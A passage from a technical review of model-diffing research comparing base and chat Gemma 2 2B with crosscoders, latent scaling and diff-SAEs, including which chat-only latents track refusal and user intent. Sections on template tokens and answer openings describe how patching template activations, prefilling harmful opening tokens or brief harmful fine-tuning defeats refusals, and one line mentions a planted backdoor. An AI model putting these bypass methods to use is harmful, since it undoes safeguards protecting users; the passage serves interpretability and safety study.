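If latent decoupling occurs, some chat-only latents should have a base-only partner that points in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02, so these pairs cannot be due to chance.

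They then measured how often the two latents in a pair fire separately. A token counts as a separate firing if one latent is above 70% of the pair's maximum strength while the other is below 30%. The divergence score is the number of separate firings divided by the number of tokens on which at least one latent is above 70%. A score of 0 means the two never fire separately, and 1 means every strong firing is separate.

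About 60% of the pairs fire mainly in different contexts, and some never overlap. Pairs that overlap a lot are cases of latent decoupling, where one concept is split into two latents. Pairs with almost no overlap are harder to call artifacts, because the chat-only latent fires in contexts where the base model doesn't represent the concept. But the latent's direction already exists in the base model, so these pairs are examples of post-training moving an existing concept to new contexts, as Galichin and colleagues proposed for refusal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the same process explained the equal numbers of exclusive latents in their Claude models.

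The 109 pairs account for only a small part of the false latents, since they cover 3.4% of the chat-only latents and 7.6% of the base-only ones. Decoupling can also occur without an exact partner, when the base model's version of a concept is spread over several other latents. The reconstruction ratio detects these cases, which a search for near-identical directions misses. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a close match among the latents with a relative decoder norm below 0.6.

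### Variants of BatchTopK

BatchTopK still favours shared latents, and Minder and colleagues tried two changes to the rule.

The first variant changed how the crosscoder ranks latents when choosing which ones stay active. It multiplies a latent's firing strength by the length of its two decoder vectors concatenated into one, instead of by the sum of their lengths. For a latent firing at strength 10 with two unit-length vectors, this lowers the ranking value from 20 to 14.1, while an exclusive latent keeps its value of 10. Exclusive latents are therefore more likely to stay active, but the variant did not find more chat-specific ones.

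The second, the rule from the previous section that selects active latents separately for each model, did not find more chat-specific latents either. Neither ν nor the decoder norm can reveal a concept that the dictionary did not learn, so any rare concept that the standard rule crowds out stays undetected.

### Latent scaling with other dictionaries

The formula for β uses only a direction, its firing strengths and activations from both models, so it also works without a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of Gemma's chat model and used latent scaling to select the latents that the base model lacked. They found many more chat-specific latents this way than with the crosscoder, and these were highly interpretable. The selected latents also fired about as often as shared ones, while the crosscoder's chat-specific latents fired unusually often.

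The drawback is that an SAE uses one latent for a concept wherever it occurs. If the chat model uses a concept from the base model in new contexts as well as the original ones, the ratio averages over both, and the latent may look shared. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for the new contexts.

The same approach failed with an SAE trained on the base model and run on the chat model's activations, because the latents that latent scaling selected were not interpretable. OpenAI's team, however, had found the persona latents behind emergent misalignment with a dictionary trained only on pretraining text. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the template tokens may interfere, the base and chat models may differ too much, or their SAE may have been too small. Unlike OpenAI, they also trained it on a mixture of web text and conversations.

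### What later crosscoders adopted

Researchers who train crosscoders now mostly use BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* both cite the L1 artifacts as the reason. Jiralerspong and Bricken use it with 200 active latents per token to compare models of different families, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* combines it with designated shared latents. Dumas and colleagues think any rule that directly limits the number of active latents would probably work as well, since the artifacts come from a penalty that grows with firing strength.

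A better sparsity rule does not prevent artifacts caused by differences in the data on each side. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained crosscoders on Qwen3 4B and a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. As a control, they fed activations from the base model to both sides. When the two sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders had any latents that scored as specific to one side. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, 50 to 200 times as many latents scored as specific as in the comparison between the two models.

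The Gemma comparisons avoid this because both models read the same tokens, including the chat template, which Kissane's group had left out. The base model was never trained to use that template, so some of the latents that pass every test may partly reflect this lack of training.

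## Gemma 2 2B: what the confirmed chat-specific features represent and do

Nearly all of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder pass the latent scaling checks. To find out what a latent represents, Minder and colleagues collected texts on which it fires at five levels, from barely to near its maximum, and guessed what the texts had in common. They then wrote short prompts to confirm or refine the guess. The paper describes 15 latents with a clear interpretation. These are the best cases, not a random sample, so they show which kinds of concept the chat-only latents represent but not how common each kind is.

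### What the latents fire on

Five of the 15 latents relate to refusal. Four of these fire on the user's message, and the test prompts separate them well. The numbers are each latent's strongest firing on any token:

| Latent | User asks how to make a bomb | User asks why men are evil | User admits to disliking the French | User asks whether sex should be painful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 (harmful instructions) | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
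| 24613 (harmful content) | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 20384 (stereotypes) | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736 (sensitive topics) | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

The last prompt is a health question that a chat model ought to answer, yet latent 7736 fires on it strongly. These latents therefore seem to represent the kind of message the user has sent, and whether the model refuses must depend on more than any one of them. (The paper's summary list gives 24613 and 20384 each other's descriptions, but the test prompts settle which is which.)

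The fifth latent, 38009, fires after the assistant has refused a request. Its activation reached 44.8 after a refusal to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after a reply that declined to answer "Where is Paris?". The second question is harmless, so the latent responds to the refusal rather than to harm in the request. The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed is an average over many harmful requests, so it probably blends several of these latents.

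Five more latents respond to other properties of a message. For each of them, the researchers found pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words:

| Latent | Fires when the user | Strong example | Weak example | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14350 | states something false | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) | 0.33 |
| 2138 | asks about the model's own feelings, experiences or preferences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 0.43 |
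| 6583 | asks for information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 0.25 |
| 4622 | wants a detailed answer | a detailed recipe for apple cake (82.2) | a one-sentence recipe (0) | 0.08 |
| 10925 | wants a summary | a request to summarize a passage (100.6) | a request to critique the same passage (16.7) | 0.20 |

Judged by the reconstruction ratio, requests for detail are the least present in the base model and personal questions the most.

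Of the last five latents, 62019 is another that fires on false statements. The others fire on requests that leave out necessary information (58070), requests to rewrite or paraphrase (54087), jokes (50586) and the length of answer the user wants (69447, strongest when the user asks for a paragraph).

Nearly all 15 features pick out something about a message that determines what a good reply looks like. One would expect post-training to teach this, but the labels may be too specific. Latent 6583 also fires on a question about how a baseball team played yesterday, but not on a question about who the team is. It would behave the same way on the test prompts if it represented facts that quickly go out of date, which a base model could learn from news articles.

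Two of the concepts also appear in the L1 crosscoder, which has one chat-specific latent for questions beyond the model's knowledge and another for questions about Gemma itself. This makes it unlikely that these latents are accidents of the sparsity rule. Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on the same activations, though, so the agreement is little evidence that the concepts would appear in other layers or other data. Another L1 latent fires on divisive subjects, reaching 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and zero on the same question about flowers. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, above the limit of 0.5, so the base model already represents much of that concept.

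### Automatic interpretability scores

The team also ran its automatic interpretability test on 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, because a few chosen examples can make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher error and reconstruction ratios scored lower, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same whatever the ratios.

Most of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents are not chat-only, yet they are as easy to describe as the chat-only ones. A good interpretability score therefore shows that a latent has a consistent meaning, but not that the meaning is specific to the chat model.

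### Steering with refusal latents

To check that the chat model uses these directions, the researchers steered it with two refusal latents while it read the prompt "How do I make cheese?". At every token of the prompt, they changed the layer 13 activation to

h(chat) + α × (the latent's maximum firing strength) × d(chat)

and then let the model answer without further changes.

With latent 70149 at α = 1, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mentioned specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. Latent 20384 worked best at α = 5, where the model warned about harmful stereotypes and said that people should not be reduced to them. Each refusal fits the messages on which its latent normally fires, so the two directions seem to represent different reasons to refuse in the later layers.

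Neither refusal lasted, and after its warning the model went on to describe how cheese is made. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can correct itself despite the steering. A simpler explanation is that they steered only the prompt, so the steering added no refusal signal to the answer's tokens and the model could still tell that the question was harmless. Steering the answer as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

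This is a small test, with one prompt, two latents and no comparison with a random direction of the same size. An α of 5 also adds five times the strongest activation the team observed, which is well beyond anything in the data. A random direction would be unlikely to produce a lecture about stereotypes, though, so the directions probably carry the meanings the team gave them. The team steered only the chat model, so the result does not show whether the base model would respond to the same directions. *Base LLMs refuse too* ran that kind of test for the overall refusal direction, and two base models responded.

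### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

Steering shows that a latent can change an answer. It does not show how much of the difference between the two models the latents account for. For that, Minder and colleagues patched latents into the base model's activations and measured how closely the result reproduced the chat model's predictions. The test has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a conversation up to layer 13 and take its activation at each token.
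2. For a chosen set S of latents, replace the base version of each latent with the chat version:

   h(S) = h(base) + Σ fⱼ (dⱼ(chat) − dⱼ(base)), summed over the latents j in S

3. Feed h(S) to the chat model's remaining layers, in place of its own activation.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities q with the chat model's usual probabilities p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t.

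A divergence of zero means the patched model's predictions exactly match the chat model's. For a chat-only latent, the base vector is close to zero, so step 2 amounts to adding the chat vector. For a shared latent, step 2 adds only the difference between the two vectors.

The team used 512 conversations with answers that the chat model wrote. They report the average over whole answers and over the second to tenth tokens, which the paper calls the first nine. They left out the first token to keep the test comparable with a later one on template tokens, which would have had an unfair advantage on that token.

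The complete base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer, with a divergence of 1.69 over the first nine tokens and 0.482 over the whole answer. Much of this disappears when the chat model's later layers read unmodified base activations, which lowers the divergence to 1.047 and 0.282. The KL gap that the latents have to close is what remains:

| What replaces the base activation | Gap closed, whole answer | Gap closed, first nine tokens |
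|---|---|---|
| All BatchTopK latents | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, top half of 3,176 by decoder norm | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 5% | 6% |
| L1, top half of 3,176 by decoder norm | 15% | 29% |
| L1, bottom half | 14% | 41% |

The relative decoder norm identifies the latents that matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder, where the latents it ranks lower work better at the start of an answer. When the team ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half performed nearly as well as the top half of BatchTopK. The L1 dictionary therefore did contain useful latents, mixed in with the artifacts. With all latents patched in, the two crosscoders close almost the same share of the gap.

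The 50% figure is the effect of the top half of the latents, not just the confirmed chat-specific ones. That half contains 1,588 latents, but only 134 in the whole dictionary are chat-only. When Dumas and colleagues selected crosscoder latents by latent scaling, with ratios below 0.3 or below 0.6, they recovered only about 10 to 20% of the gap. The whole dictionary recovers about 60%, so much of the rest probably comes from latents that exist in both models with slightly different vectors, which a list of chat-only latents leaves out.

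The firing strengths fⱼ also come from an encoder that takes the activations of both models as input, so the patch carries information from the chat model into the base activation. Using it to turn a base model into a chat model would require running both. The test measures how much of the difference passes through a set of latents, but it does not show that the base model could have computed when to use them.

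### What the dictionary misses

The crosscoder's reconstruction error is the part of an activation it fails to rebuild. The researchers tested this error separately by adding the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction. Over whole answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together. Dumas and colleagues put both figures at about 60%.

The two shares can add up to more than 100% because, for small differences, divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. A patch that moves an activation halfway towards its target then removes about three quarters of the divergence.

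The crosscoder can miss this much while explaining 87 to 88% of the variance because most of an activation is common to both models, and training rewards the crosscoder for rebuilding that common part. If the difference between the models made up 5% of the variance, for example, a dictionary could miss all of it and still explain 88%. A dictionary trained directly on the difference leaves much less of the gap in its error.

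The crosscoder does better at the start of an answer, where the latents closed 78% of the gap and the error alone closed 45%. This fits the catalogue, since most of those latents represent what the user wants, which strongly affects the opening words of a reply. Over a long answer, the chat model must differ from the base model in many small ways that the dictionary does not represent well.

Repeating the test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M with the L1 crosscoder gave the same pattern. Other models wrote the answers in that dataset, so the result does not depend on text from Gemma.

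### Is the assistant's identity new?

A latent can pass every check for being chat-specific and still represent a concept the base model already had, but that is now active in new contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. Latent 14350, for false statements, is a good candidate for such a case. Du and colleagues found that a probe trained on a base model separates true from false statements in chat models almost as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. The base version of Gemma may also represent falsehood, but not at the points in a conversation where the chat model does.

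Latent 2138, another confirmed latent, represents personal questions and fires most strongly on questions about Gemma itself. Its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is among the highest of the 134 chat-only latents, so it is one of the confirmed concepts most present in the base model. This is surprising because a sense of being a particular assistant might seem to require post-training.

Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the base Gemma 2 2B, step by step, with those of the chat version. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. They also asked these mixed models who had trained them. Early in the replacement, the answer was "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The models named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

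Their explanation is that the chat layers represent being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot most common in the pretraining text. If so, the general idea of a chatbot and the name "Gemma" enter at different depths, and a crosscoder at layer 13 could find only the first. The result comes from a footnote about one model and one question, so it is only suggestive.

It fits the Persona Selection Model, a broader hypothesis that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the base model should already have most of what the Assistant needs.

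The most direct test is in *The Assistant Axis*, which found that adding a chat model's assistant direction to a base model brings out helpful human types. The researchers had chat models play 275 roles, such as a jester or a consultant, and computed the direction as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

They then gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. With more of the assistant direction, the completions described therapists and consultants more often and religious or spiritual callings less often. The paper suggests that the direction's link to being an AI comes from post-training, which only partly matches the layer-replacement result. The half-converted Gemma already described itself as an AI product, but some of its layers came from the chat model.

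In a second comparison in the paper, the base version of Gemma 2 27B read role-play answers written by the chat version, and the main directions along which the roles varied were nearly identical in the two models. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both models read the same text, in which each character speaks in a distinctive way. The base model may only need to recognize the characters, which is a lesser ability than having a default character of its own.

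*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied how early such directions appear in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Base models do not follow instructions to take on a character, so the researchers described a person named Alex who had a given trait and let the model continue the story. They subtracted the average activation for the opposite trait from the average for the given trait and steered the model with the difference.

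Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished chat model. A direction can therefore keep its effect through post-training even after rotating substantially, so a low cosine similarity between a base and a chat direction is weak evidence that the chat concept is new. The study covered four traits, which did not include the assistant character.

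The assistant character may depend on a few latents. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B when the model answered as itself, played a character such as a dog or a janitor, or wrote a story. After filtering, between 108 and 225 latents remained at each of three layers. Only eight of them at layer 9, five at layer 17 and two at layer 22 brought out the assistant when the team steered with them. Steering with some of these made a role-played character admit to being an AI, and steering with others made the model discuss how it would play the part instead of playing it.

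The role-played characters kept much of the assistant's set of latents, while characters in stories had almost none of it. The model may therefore treat a role as something the assistant does and a story character as someone else. Danilov's team did not run the base model, so the experiment cannot show whether these few latents formed during pretraining.

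## Chat template tokens: where the new features fire

Chat software does not pass a user's message to the model as bare text. It wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends. For the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a conversation with a single question has these tokens, in order:

| Token | How much of the request the model has read |
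|---|---|
| Beginning-of-text marker | none |
| Start-of-turn marker | none |
| The word "user" | none |
| Line break | none |
| The user's message | the words so far |
| End-of-turn marker | all |
| Line break | all |
| Start-of-turn marker | all |
| The word "model" | all |
| Line break | all, and the model predicts the first token of its answer here |

A token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations on the four template tokens before the message are therefore the same for every request, while those on the five after it can reflect the whole message. Because these five tokens never change, any difference in their activations between two requests comes from the requests. The model also has little to predict at these positions, because each token except the last is always followed by the same one. Post-training could plausibly teach the model to use these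 positions to summarize the request. Llama 3's template also has five tokens after the message, with "assistant" in place of "model", while Llama 2 and Mistral have only a short closing marker.

### How many latents fire there

Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, or about 54, fire on template tokens more than half the time they fire. This group includes most of the chat-only latents with the lowest ν, which latent scaling suggests are the most specific to the chat model.

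Among the 15 latents interpreted by hand, the share of firings on template tokens ranges from 16% to 97%, with a median of 48%. Two of these latents respond to false statements by the user. One fires mostly on the words of the message, with 16% of its firings on template tokens, while the other has 48%. Perhaps the first detects the error as the user makes it and the second carries that information forward to the answer.

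The L1 crosscoder shows the same pattern. Four of its five interpreted latents pass the checks for chat-specificity, and 72% to 93% of their firings are on template tokens. The fifth, for divisive subjects, has only 20% of its firings there, and it fails the checks because its reconstruction ratio is too high.

### Swapping in chat activations only at the template

To find out how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues reran their KL-gap test without the crosscoder. They gave the chat model's later layers the chat activation at every template token and the base activation everywhere else. The first row below is the gap with base activations throughout, and the last two rows follow from the shares of the gap that the latents closed in the earlier test:

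| What the later layers receive | Divergence, whole answer | Divergence, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations only | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Chat activations at template tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base activations plus the top half of 3,176 BatchTopK latents | about 0.23 | about 0.52 |
| Base activations plus all BatchTopK latents | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

The test leaves out the first answer token because the model predicts it at the last template token, where the patch supplies the chat model's own activation.

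The template patch changes only a few tokens, yet the paper describes its result as equal to or slightly better than patching the most chat-specific half of the latents. At the start of the answer, the template patch closes 52% of the gap and patching the latents closes 50%. Over whole answers, the template patch closes 15%, while patching the latents ranked by decoder norm closes 18%.

After the patch, about half of the early gap and 85% of the whole-answer gap remain. The patch replaces the entire activation at the template tokens, including whatever the crosscoder failed to learn, so what remains must come from the message and the answer. Differences in activation at the answer tokens add up over a long answer.

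The similar scores also don't show that the template patch and the latents close the same part of the gap. Patching both at once would test this, as would patching in chat activations everywhere except the template.

### Safety decisions in the template region

A study of refusal that used no dictionaries points to the same positions. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length. They compared what six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families did at the tokens between the message and the answer, which they call the template region.

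On harmful requests, many attention heads shifted the last template token's attention from the message to the template region. One head in Llama 3 8B, for example, attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the word "assistant" in a harmful one. In Llama 2 7B, most of the attention that left the message went instead to the first token of the text.

Attention weights alone don't show that a model uses what it attends to, so the group also intervened. To score how likely the model was to comply, they used the same kind of average difference that Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal. This score separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. They then replaced the information that attention heads read from a harmful request with the corresponding information from a harmless one, either at the message tokens or at the template tokens. Replacing it at the template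 tokens in a few important heads was enough to move the score a long way towards compliance, while replacing it at the message tokens had much less effect in most of the models, even across many heads.

Keeping the template patch in place while the models wrote their answers made them comply with harmful requests about as often as specialised jailbreak attacks did, or more often. Some patched answers began with unrelated content. For example, when asked for tips on violence, Llama 3 8B opened with "A simple math problem!", probably because the patch carried over material from the harmless request. The template region therefore seems to hold a summary of the request's subject as well as a judgment about harm.

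*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into a partly written answer and trains a probe on the activations there. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers far more clearly than those at the answer's last token, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. Even the single word "assistant" worked much better than a line break. Position alone does not explain this difference, because the model had processed just as much of the text at the line break.

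All of this evidence comes from chat models. It shows that they rely on the template region, but without a base model for comparison, it cannot show that post-training created the directions found there.

### The first few tokens of the answer

If the template region sums up the request, post-training should have its largest effect on the opening of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. It compared the base and chat models' next-token predictions at each position of harmful answers, which a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for 330 harmful instructions. The predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. The KL-gap test on Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern on ordinary conversations.

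Qi and colleagues also found that the two chat models began 96% to 97% of their answers to harmful instructions with a stock refusal phrase. When they forced the base models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, and post-training mainly had to make them start one.

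Supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the chat models' rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the first few tokens of its answers changed the most.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data and rewards. People rarely write example answers that start out harmful and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written later. Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with standard preference training on three models. On average, the curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The concentration at the start may therefore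 result from current post-training methods, and a crosscoder trained on a model with deeper safety training might find fewer refusal latents that fire on the template.

### Unfamiliar tokens as a confound

A latent that fires on template tokens could score as chat-only simply because the chat model has learned to process those tokens and the base model hasn't. A base model's training data rarely or never includes them, so the model's activations there may be unusual for reasons unrelated to conversation.

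Unfamiliar formatting can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) tested a base model in a chat format it had never learned. The model could still answer mathematics questions, but its scores dropped sharply on coding, science and instruction-following tests. The researchers used plain prompts for their main comparison because the chat format would have inflated the apparent gains from post-training. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) say the chat template may also have confounded their results on Gemma 2 2B. They measured which SAE latents fire together in the base and chat versions and found a larger shift than in their lightly trained Qwen models.

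The simplest form of this explanation fails for the latents that Minder and colleagues tested with matched prompts. Template tokens account for 93% of latent 4622's firings, but the latent distinguishes a request for a detailed recipe from a request for a one-sentence recipe even when the template is identical. It must therefore represent something about the request.

The base model may have the same concept but fail to represent it on template tokens, whose purpose it never learned. Latent scaling cannot rule this out, because a latent that fires mostly on template tokens will have a low ν whether the base model lacks the concept entirely or only at those positions.

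The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the base model has a concept at full strength on ordinary words and not at all on template tokens. If a share t of the latent's firings are on the template and all firings are equally strong, ν should be 1 − t. For six of the interpreted latents, that gives:

| Latent | Firings on template tokens | ν expected from unfamiliar tokens alone | Measured reconstruction ratio |
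|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 (the model has refused) | 96.6% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4622 (detailed answer wanted) | 93.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 50586 (jokes) | 68.3% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 24613 (harmful content) | 54.3% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 70149 (harmful instructions) | 27.0% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 14350 (false statements) | 16.0% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

For the first three latents, unfamiliar tokens could fully explain the low ratio. For the last three, and for the nine interpreted latents not shown, the measured ratio is well below the expected one, so the base model must also represent the concept less on ordinary words. Stronger firing on the template would narrow the gap, because latent scaling weights each token by the square of the firing strength, but latent 70149 would have to fire about three times as strongly there to close it.

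Even this check is imperfect. The user's message comes after the opening markers, so an unfamiliar template could also disturb the base model's activations on the user's words. The template-patching test has the same problem. Some of the gap it closes may come from correcting unusual base activations that the chat model's later layers cannot use, rather than from anything specific to chat.

Other results from Leong and colleagues make it less likely that these directions only mark special tokens. Harmfulness probes trained on template tokens in the middle layers also detected harmful content in the first 50 tokens of the answer, which include no special tokens. In a small test on Gemma 2 2B, a quotation mark at the end of the prompt carried much of the same information as the template. Language models often store information at punctuation tokens, which suggests that post-training may have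 extended this existing behavior to the template.

### Comparisons that change or drop the template

For the Llama crosscoders, Minder and colleagues replaced three kinds of marker with ordinary single tokens. They used line breaks for the marker that opens a role header, and "####" for the markers that close the header and end a turn. The BatchTopK crosscoders still found chat-only latents in both Llama models, so such latents can appear without special markers. But the replacement doesn't make the layout familiar to the base model, and it gives the chat model a different format from the one it learned in post-training.

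Kissane's group did not use the chat template, and they classed 1.6% of their crosscoder's latents as chat-only. The figure was 4.3% for Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which also had a larger dictionary. Kissane's group still found a chat-only latent for the end of an instruction that fires about where the template would be. This supports the view that the place in the conversation matters more than the special tokens, but the latent could be an artifact of the L1 penalty the group used.

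Even without the template, it is unclear which differences count as chat concepts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for signs of chat training in the activations on the first few tokens of a text. For Llama 3.2 1B, the tokens that an automatic grader linked to chat training were mostly structural, and the researchers counted them as false positives.

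Base and chat versions of one model normally share a tokenizer, so researchers can compare them token by token. Models from different families often split text differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align the models' activations. If one model's tokenizer produces "1989" and the other's produces "198" and "9", the algorithm extends the shorter piece until the text matches. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece, which they hope captures the meaning of the earlier tokens. Matching by text cannot pair Gemma's "model" with Llama's "assistant", so comparing template tokens across families requires a shared conversation format.

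## Dictionaries trained on the difference between two models' activations

A crosscoder has to rebuild both models' activations in full, so most of its active latents go to content that the two models share. A diff-SAE removes most of that content before training starts. Researchers run the same text through the base and chat models, subtract one activation from the other at each token, and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

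Δ = h(chat) − h(base)

Δ̂ = m + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each latent has a single decoder vector, which describes a change from one model to the other. Dumas and colleagues trained diff-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found that they captured much more of the behavioural difference between the models than a crosscoder did.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose an activation has length 10 in both models and the two versions differ by a vector of length 2. A crosscoder that reconstructed both as their midpoint would ignore everything post-training changed at that token, yet its squared error would be 1 + 1 = 2, only 1% of the total squared length of 200. For a diff-SAE, the vector of length 2 is the whole target. The difference can be this small relative to the activations in practice. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in a small model and found that the difference accounted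 for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance.

The crosscoder's loss also ignores how its two errors relate. If e(chat) and e(base) are the reconstruction errors, the crosscoder's estimate of the difference is off by e(chat) − e(base), which has squared length

‖e(chat)‖² + ‖e(base)‖² − 2 e(chat) · e(base)

The loss contains the two squared lengths but not the last term. If both errors have length 3 and are identical, they cancel, and the crosscoder reconstructs the difference exactly. If they are at right angles, the squared error in the difference is 18, more than four times the squared length of the difference itself. The reconstruction loss is 18 in both cases, so training does not push the errors to cancel.

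Replying to a reader, Dumas and colleagues suggested adding the missing term to the loss with a weight λ between −1 and 0:

‖e(chat)‖² + ‖e(base)‖² + 2λ e(chat) · e(base)

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary crosscoder. At λ = −1 only the difference counts, which makes it almost a diff-SAE, except that the encoder still reads both activations. They had not yet tried it. *Delta-Crosscoder* combines the methods differently, by reserving some of a crosscoder's latents for the activation difference.

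Subtraction does not completely remove shared content, because the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version. If the chat model represented the subject of a sentence in the same way as the base model but 10% more strongly, a tenth of the base model's representation would remain in Δ, and the diff-SAE would use latents to represent it.

If post-training shifts every activation by the same amount, the constant vector m absorbs the shift and no latent represents it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that average differences revealed the subject of narrow fine-tuning but showed no clear trace of chat training in Qwen3 1.7B or two Llama 3 models. Chat training probably changes activations differently on different tokens, which is a reason to break the difference into latents instead of averaging it.

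### How much of the KL gap the diff-SAE closes

To run the KL-gap test on a diff-SAE, Dumas and colleagues added Δ̂ to the base activation before the chat model's later layers read it. As with the crosscoder, they also patched in the error alone:

| Dictionary | Only latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 | All latents | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 10–20% | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 40–60% | 88% | 30% |

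The last two columns add up to about 120% in both rows. For small changes, divergence behaves like a squared length, so the gap divides into a part R from the reconstruction, a part E from the error, and an overlap that is positive when both shift the predictions in the same direction. Patching in the reconstruction leaves only E, and patching in the error leaves only R. Both patches remove the overlap, so both shares include it and their sum exceeds 100%.

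For the crosscoder, each patch leaves 40% of the gap, so R and E are 40% each and the overlap is 20%. For the diff-SAE, R is 70%, E is 12% and the overlap is 18%. These estimates are rough because the approximation fails where the two models disagree strongly. They suggest that the diff-SAE's reconstruction affects predictions about six times as much as its error does, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error affect them about equally.

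The diff-SAE closed more of the gap even though it explained less variance, 82% compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues see this as a hint that some of the difference between the models is noise with no effect on behaviour. However, the 82% is measured on the difference and the 91% on the chat activation, so the diff-SAE can explain less variance and still have a much smaller error. With the lengths from the earlier example, missing 9% of the chat activation leaves a squared error of 9, while missing 18% of the difference leaves 0.72.

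The KL-gap test also favors the diff-SAE, which is trained to reconstruct Δ. If Δ̂ equalled Δ, the patch would turn the base activation into the chat activation and close the whole gap, whatever the individual latents meant. The 88% is therefore good evidence that the reconstruction keeps the changes that matter, but weak evidence that each latent represents one concept. In a separate analysis of the latents, Dumas and colleagues found that the chat-specific ones were highly interpretable and did not have the unusually high firing rates of the crosscoder's exclusive latents.

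#### A control with 2,304 latents

The diff-SAE had many more latents below each ν threshold than the crosscoder, which might have explained its advantage. To check, Dumas and colleagues trained diff-SAEs with as few as 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activation. The smallest explained 76% of the variance. It closed 37% of the gap using only latents with ν below 0.3, 55% using those below 0.6, and 82% using all of them. It did much better than Minder and colleagues' crosscoder at about one thirty-second the size, so the number of latents explains little of the difference.

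The control kept the number of active latents at 100 per token. A diff-SAE can use all 100 to represent the difference, while a crosscoder with the same limit needs many of them for shared content. Testing a diff-SAE with ten active latents would show how much of the diff-SAE's advantage comes from having more latents available for the difference.

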